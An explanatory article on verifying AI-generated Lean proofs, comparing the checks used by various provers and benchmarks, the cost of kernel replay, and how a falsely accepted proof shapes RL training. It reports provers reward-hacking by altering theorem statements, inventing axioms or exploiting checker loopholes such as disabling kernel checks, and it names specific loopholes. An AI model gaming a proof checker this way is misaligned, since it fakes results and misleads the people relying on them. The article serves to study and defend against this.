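The Arena calculated the times from instruction counts. The command also runs a variant of the official kernel with a hardened memory allocator, which stops the program if something corrupts its memory instead of letting it silently return a wrong answer.

In October de Moura expected Carneiro to finish verifying lean4lean within a few months. By December Breitner had heard rumours that AI had completed the theoretical part, though nobody had published it. Because lean4lean closely follows the C++ code, its verification will also be the best test of the official kernel's algorithm. Carneiro's work on it uncovered one soundness bug before 2026.

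When the kernels disagree, users can't tell from the result alone which one is wrong. lean4lean currently rejects seven of the Arena's valid tests, including a large development on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, so a single rejection may be a false alarm. De Moura asks users to send such cases to Lean's developers.

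## Which checks run in training and evaluation, and what models have done

Extra kernels protect only the people who run them. Many of the AI provers and benchmarks that appeared in 2025 and 2026 check only that Lean compiles the file without an error and finds no `sorry`. By the summer of 2026, several benchmarks had moved to SafeVerify or comparator. Published accounts of training mostly describe weaker checks than these, although a model in training can be rewarded repeatedly for exploiting the same loophole.

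### From a clean compile to comparator

The lightest checks come from servers that keep many Lean sessions open at once. Kimina Lean Server holds mathlib in memory across a pool of REPL processes and reports errors and uses of `sorry`. Vamshi and Yang used it to guide their search and checked axioms only afterwards. Kim and Yun reward any proof that "passes the Lean verifier", but do not specify whether an extra axiom or an altered statement counts as a failure.

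Some teams also compare source text, because a model that writes its own lemmas can rewrite the theorem too. *FATE* (2025), a benchmark of problems in advanced algebra, removes the comments from a generated file and extracts its definitions, instances, lemmas and theorems. Every such declaration in the original problem has to reappear exactly and in the same order, and the file then has to pass the REPL without errors or `sorry`. This catches a reworded theorem, but the model may still add declarations of its own. The instance Rute used to turn `+` into multiplication would apparently pass, because adding it leaves the text of the original problem unchanged.

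*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan. A server running Lean 4.15 first marks each proof as passed, failed or dependent on `sorry`. A small parser then turns the proof and the original statement into syntax trees and checks that they are consistent. Meituan runs both steps when it collects training data and when it evaluates the model. A syntax tree shows how the symbols group, but not which instance the elaborator will choose for `+`. The check can't compare what the two statements mean, so it has to recognise suspicious code around the theorem.

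Other teams read the axiom report. *Aristotle* (2025) describes Harmonic's prover, which searches for proofs through a REPL. Once the search finds a proof, the system writes out a complete file and runs Lean on it separately to check for kernel errors and list the axioms. In December 2025, Rute asked whether anyone used comparator, and Thomas Zhu replied that the Seed-Prover team had used neither comparator nor SafeVerify. The team required no errors, no `sorry` warnings and only the three standard axioms, and it compared the statements of its final submissions. Boris Alexeev checked his Erdős proofs by hand or with his own script, which he called "definitely easily exploitable".

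*Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), a project that proves facts about programs on the Ethereum blockchain, found that Lean's axiom report, `#print axioms`, can miss axioms reached through imported inductive types. The project reported the issue to Lean's developers, and it was still open in October 2026. The project uses its own script to trace every declaration's dependencies from scratch, then replays the compiled library with `leanchecker`.

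The strictest pipelines use tools built to check hostile submissions. The h1 prover in *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) may use `sorry` while it explores, but its final proof has to pass SafeVerify. The system also rechecks the theorem's statement at every iteration and lets the model edit only the proof.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on 492 open conjectures about integer sequences. The models could run commands on their own machine, so they could have tampered with mathlib or the statement file. To keep tampering from affecting the result, Adamczewski split each attempt across three containers without network access. The model worked in the first, a clean copy of Lean compiled the model's source text in the second, and SafeVerify checked the compiled file in the third. *FrontierMath Erdős* uses two containers, one for the model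 and one for comparator.

In the table, a dash means that the description of the checks doesn't mention one of that kind.

| Pipeline | Errors and `sorry` | Axioms | Replay | Comparison of statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Yun, training | "passes the Lean verifier" | – | – | – |
| Vamshi and Yang, search | yes | in a later audit | – | – |
| *FATE*, evaluation | yes | – | – | source text |
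| *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, training and evaluation | yes | looks for invented axioms | – | syntax trees |
| *Aristotle*, final proofs | kernel errors | lists them | – | – |
| Seed-Prover, evaluation | yes | three standard ones | – | elaborated terms, final submissions only |
| h1, final proofs | yes | three standard ones | SafeVerify | elaborated terms |
| Adamczewski, evaluation | yes | three standard ones | SafeVerify | elaborated terms |
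| *FrontierMath Erdős*, evaluation | yes | a permitted list | comparator | elaborated terms |

These differences make scores hard to compare. A proof sketch in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* uses `native_decide`, which relies on compiled code, to prove that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. SafeVerify would reject a finished proof containing that step, even though the arithmetic is right.

When Adamczewski rechecked all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions with comparator instead of SafeVerify, another strict tool, the model's score fell from 147 conjectures to 144. Comparator rejected the proofs of five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and it accepted two proofs that had failed before only because SafeVerify ran out of resources. This change was much smaller than the one from Vamshi and Yang's axiom audit, which removed between 31% and 44% of DeepSeek's apparent successes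 on PutnamBench.

### What one false acceptance does in a group of eight

An invalid proof that passes in a benchmark adds one to a score, which someone can correct later. If one passes during training, it changes the model by an amount that depends on the results of the other attempts at the same theorem.

In the earlier example of a group of eight attempts, only one passes, by exploiting a fault in the checker. The formula that Kim and Yun use gives the passing attempt an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. In general, if a fraction $p$ of the attempts pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failing one has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

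| Accepted attempts out of eight | Advantage of each accepted attempt | Advantage of each rejected attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

A valid proof of a theorem that the model solves half the time has an advantage of +1. The lone exploit's advantage is more than two and a half times as large, because the formula gives rarer successes a larger advantage. Valid proofs are rare on the hardest theorems, so an exploit is more likely to be the only attempt that passes. If the statement is false, perhaps because someone mistranslated it into Lean, every accepted attempt is an exploit.

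The lower rows show how an exploit could spread to every attempt. Once seven of the eight attempts use it, an honest attempt that fails has an advantage of −2.65, and training pushes the model strongly away from what that attempt did. When all eight use it, every advantage is zero and the rewards no longer push the model in any direction.

Kim and Yun's method limits the effect of a single update by clipping large changes and penalising the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* keeps a form of clipping but omits the penalty. These safeguards apply to valid proofs and exploits alike, so they slow the learning of both.

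In May 2025, Rute predicted that discovering `debug.skipKernelTC` would make a training run collapse, but did not report that this had happened. Rute's closest evidence was that AI developers occasionally post in surprise that `sorry` has synonyms, presumably because their training had collapsed.

The arithmetic supports the prediction for any exploit that works on nearly every theorem and is easy to repeat. But a developer can forbid the model from turning the kernel off, and even with it off, the model would still need a tactic or metaprogram that produces a bad term. Exploits that work only occasionally, such as DeepSeek's lost error message, are harder to notice.

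### Is replay too slow for training?

The discussion in which Rute made that prediction was about how much checking people can afford. Rute described four levels:

1. **The front end.** The editor or the REPL reports no errors. This is the buggiest level, partly because it runs things in parallel, but it is usually good enough.
2. **A build with cached libraries.** Lean compiles the project and loads mathlib from existing .olean files. This is very reliable for honest work but remains open to metaprogramming tricks.
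3. **A build with cached libraries, followed by lean4checker.** Rute called this the "sweet middle ground". It fails only if the cached files are bad or the kernel has a soundness bug.
4. **A build from nothing, followed by lean4checker on everything.** This is the gold standard, but it is slow and expensive enough that people would run it only occasionally.

Rute wanted the proposed checks of axioms and statements to run at these levels too. Training could use the third level if it was fast enough, and the fourth could be kept for nightly or weekly runs and for final results. A disagreement between levels would indicate either a bug or an exploit.

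Chris Bailey objected that full replay suits the components of a paper or a high-profile result but not a training loop. He also suspected that AI companies would choose checks to fit their own budgets and training methods, even if Lean offered an official tool.

He is plainly right if full replay means rechecking all of mathlib for every attempt. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes to check the library, so a thousand attempts would take more than 560 hours of processor time. But a company can replay the library once and then replay only each new submission.

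*AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) provides timings that help separate the two sources of overhead. AXLE is a cloud service from Axiom Math that has handled more than 500 million requests. Its strict check, `verify_proof`, looks for `sorry`, extra axioms, `unsafe` declarations and altered statements, but doesn't replay anything. The team ran 1,000 real requests through `verify_proof`, SafeVerify and comparator on the same type of machine, four at a time.

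| Tool | What it sends through the kernel again | Median time | Requests per hour | Verdict within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` | nothing | 0.97 seconds | about 1,550 | 100% |
| SafeVerify | the submission's own declarations | 10.1 seconds | about 385 | 99.9% |
| comparator | the submission and the library material it uses | 95.7 seconds | about 94 | 93.8% |

The medians make the strict tools look slower than they would be in bulk use. SafeVerify's median time is ten times that of `verify_proof`, but its throughput is a quarter as high. Comparator's median is 99 times as long, but its throughput is about a sixteenth as high. The gap in throughput is smaller because a few slow proofs take up much of the total time with every tool.

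Replay may account for little of SafeVerify's ten seconds. For each request, the test compiled both the reference file and the submission, and SafeVerify had to load mathlib afresh. In a separate test on simpler checks, Xin and colleagues found that starting Lean anew took a median of 5.14 seconds per proof, compared with 1.05 seconds on AXLE, which keeps mathlib in memory. Two fresh starts would take about ten seconds. This comparison is rough because the machines and proofs were different, and timing the replay step alone would show how long it takes. But the comparison suggests that a server with mathlib already loaded could replay short submissions in little extra time.

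A training run can save more computing time by running the stricter check only on attempts that pass the quick one, since the rest earn no reward anyway. In AXLE's sample, `verify_proof` accepted 58 of the 1,000 requests. If those 58 took as long as the average request, adding SafeVerify for them would increase the total computing time by about a quarter, and adding comparator would roughly double it. The added time grows as a model improves and more of its attempts pass, but the developer could then recheck only a random sample and discard the results of any exploit it found.

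Bailey's objection therefore applies to Rute's fourth level and much less to the third. His guess about companies' preferences has held up better. Xin and colleagues warn that a checker that accepts `sorry`, bad axioms or restated theorems would teach a model to game its reward, yet they leave out replay for speed. They assume that every declaration entered the environment by the normal route, an assumption that Limperg's `falso` broke. They acknowledge the gap and recommend the slower tools for untrusted code from outside. Those tools are at least as necessary for an AI prover in training, because it makes many attempts and earns a reward for any that the checker accepts.

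### Learned tricks, requested bug hunts and demonstrations

By December 2026, Breitner had seen no AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unasked, only "publicity stunts" in which someone made an agent look sneaky. He called the worry about sneaky agents theoretical. A year earlier, in the thread *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) also said that AI had so far rarely exploited Lean's quirks.

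DeepSeek's small prover is an exception to Breitner's remark if the remark is read broadly, because nobody asked it to exploit Lean 4.9.0. But the model wrote each proof in one go, without investigating Lean as an agent might, and there is no sign that it was looking for a fault.

Meituan's report *LongCat-Flash-Prover* lists nine patterns of cheating found in what it calls a reward-hacking prover, and the team built its syntax-tree check to remove such proofs. The main text mentions altered theorems, mismatched conditions and axioms the model made up. These tricks don't need a bug in Lean, which lets anyone declare an axiom or prove a different theorem.

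Meituan's findings are therefore compatible with Breitner's. Provers have learned unprompted to pass a weak test in ways that Lean permits, but there is much less evidence of a model looking unprompted for a flaw in the kernel. The learned tricks are the more pressing problem for anyone designing a training run because they are much easier to find by chance.

The bug hunts of summer 2026 show what OpenAI's models can do when asked to look for bugs in the kernel, but not what they would do when asked for an ordinary proof. Ramana Kumar's AI-assisted Collatz "disproof" is harder to classify. It belongs with the bug hunts if Kumar asked for an exploit, but if he asked only for a proof and the model chose the exploit, it would be the clearest counterexample to Breitner's claim.

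Demonstrations by people are even weaker evidence of how models behave. Limperg's `falso` and Hanson's malformed number show that an attack is possible. In the thread on Rute's proposed standards, Niels Voss recalled that people had also broken GasStationManager's website for machine-checked programs in November 2024. GasStationManager apparently wrote SafeVerify because of it.

Large samples of ordinary use would be more informative. In their 1,000 requests, Xin and colleagues found none that wrongly passed `verify_proof` but failed one of the stricter tools. SafeVerify rejected seven submissions that the other two accepted, but only because Lean had given some private helper lemmas different internal names in the two files. This is reassuring about everyday use, but the sample contains only 58 accepted proofs, so the true share of invalid ones could be as high as about 5%, at the 95% confidence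 level. If one accepted proof in a thousand were invalid, a training run with a million accepted proofs would reward about a thousand invalid ones, yet a sample of 58 would contain none about 94% of the time.

Acceptance figures are also a poor measure of how often models try to cheat, because a strict checker rejects those attempts and they then look like any other failed proof. Companies could learn more by sorting their rejected submissions by reason and counting how many added an axiom, changed the statement or ran a metaprogram that wrote to the environment.

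Users also run into more ordinary problems. Voss noted that Harmonic's proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad used `native_decide`. Kim Morrison reviewed those uses by hand and concluded they were fine but a bit scary, because they made Lean report internal failures. Alexeev said he had unknowingly posted proofs that relied on `native_decide`. He thinks the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat is a Lean statement that doesn't match the intended theorem.

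### Buzzard's tests and OpenAI's papers

In November 2026, Kevin Buzzard posted four questions on Xena that he says people should answer before they treat a theorem as correct because of its Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote the code. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper, and the second is whether the code compiles.

Whether the Lean code states the intended theorem already matters for the papers that OpenAI released in October. By Buzzard's count, 290 of their theorems come with Lean code, but for about 38 of these, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formal proofs were incomplete and included what it had. As with Lech's conjecture, even the strictest tools could accept a file that doesn't state the intended theorem.

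Compiling a proof can take more computing resources than any other check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, and the proof compiled there.

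For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet answered all four questions. Buzzard had no reason to think any of the tests would fail. The code is public, so anyone with a large enough computer can run the tests. OpenAI has retracted three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.
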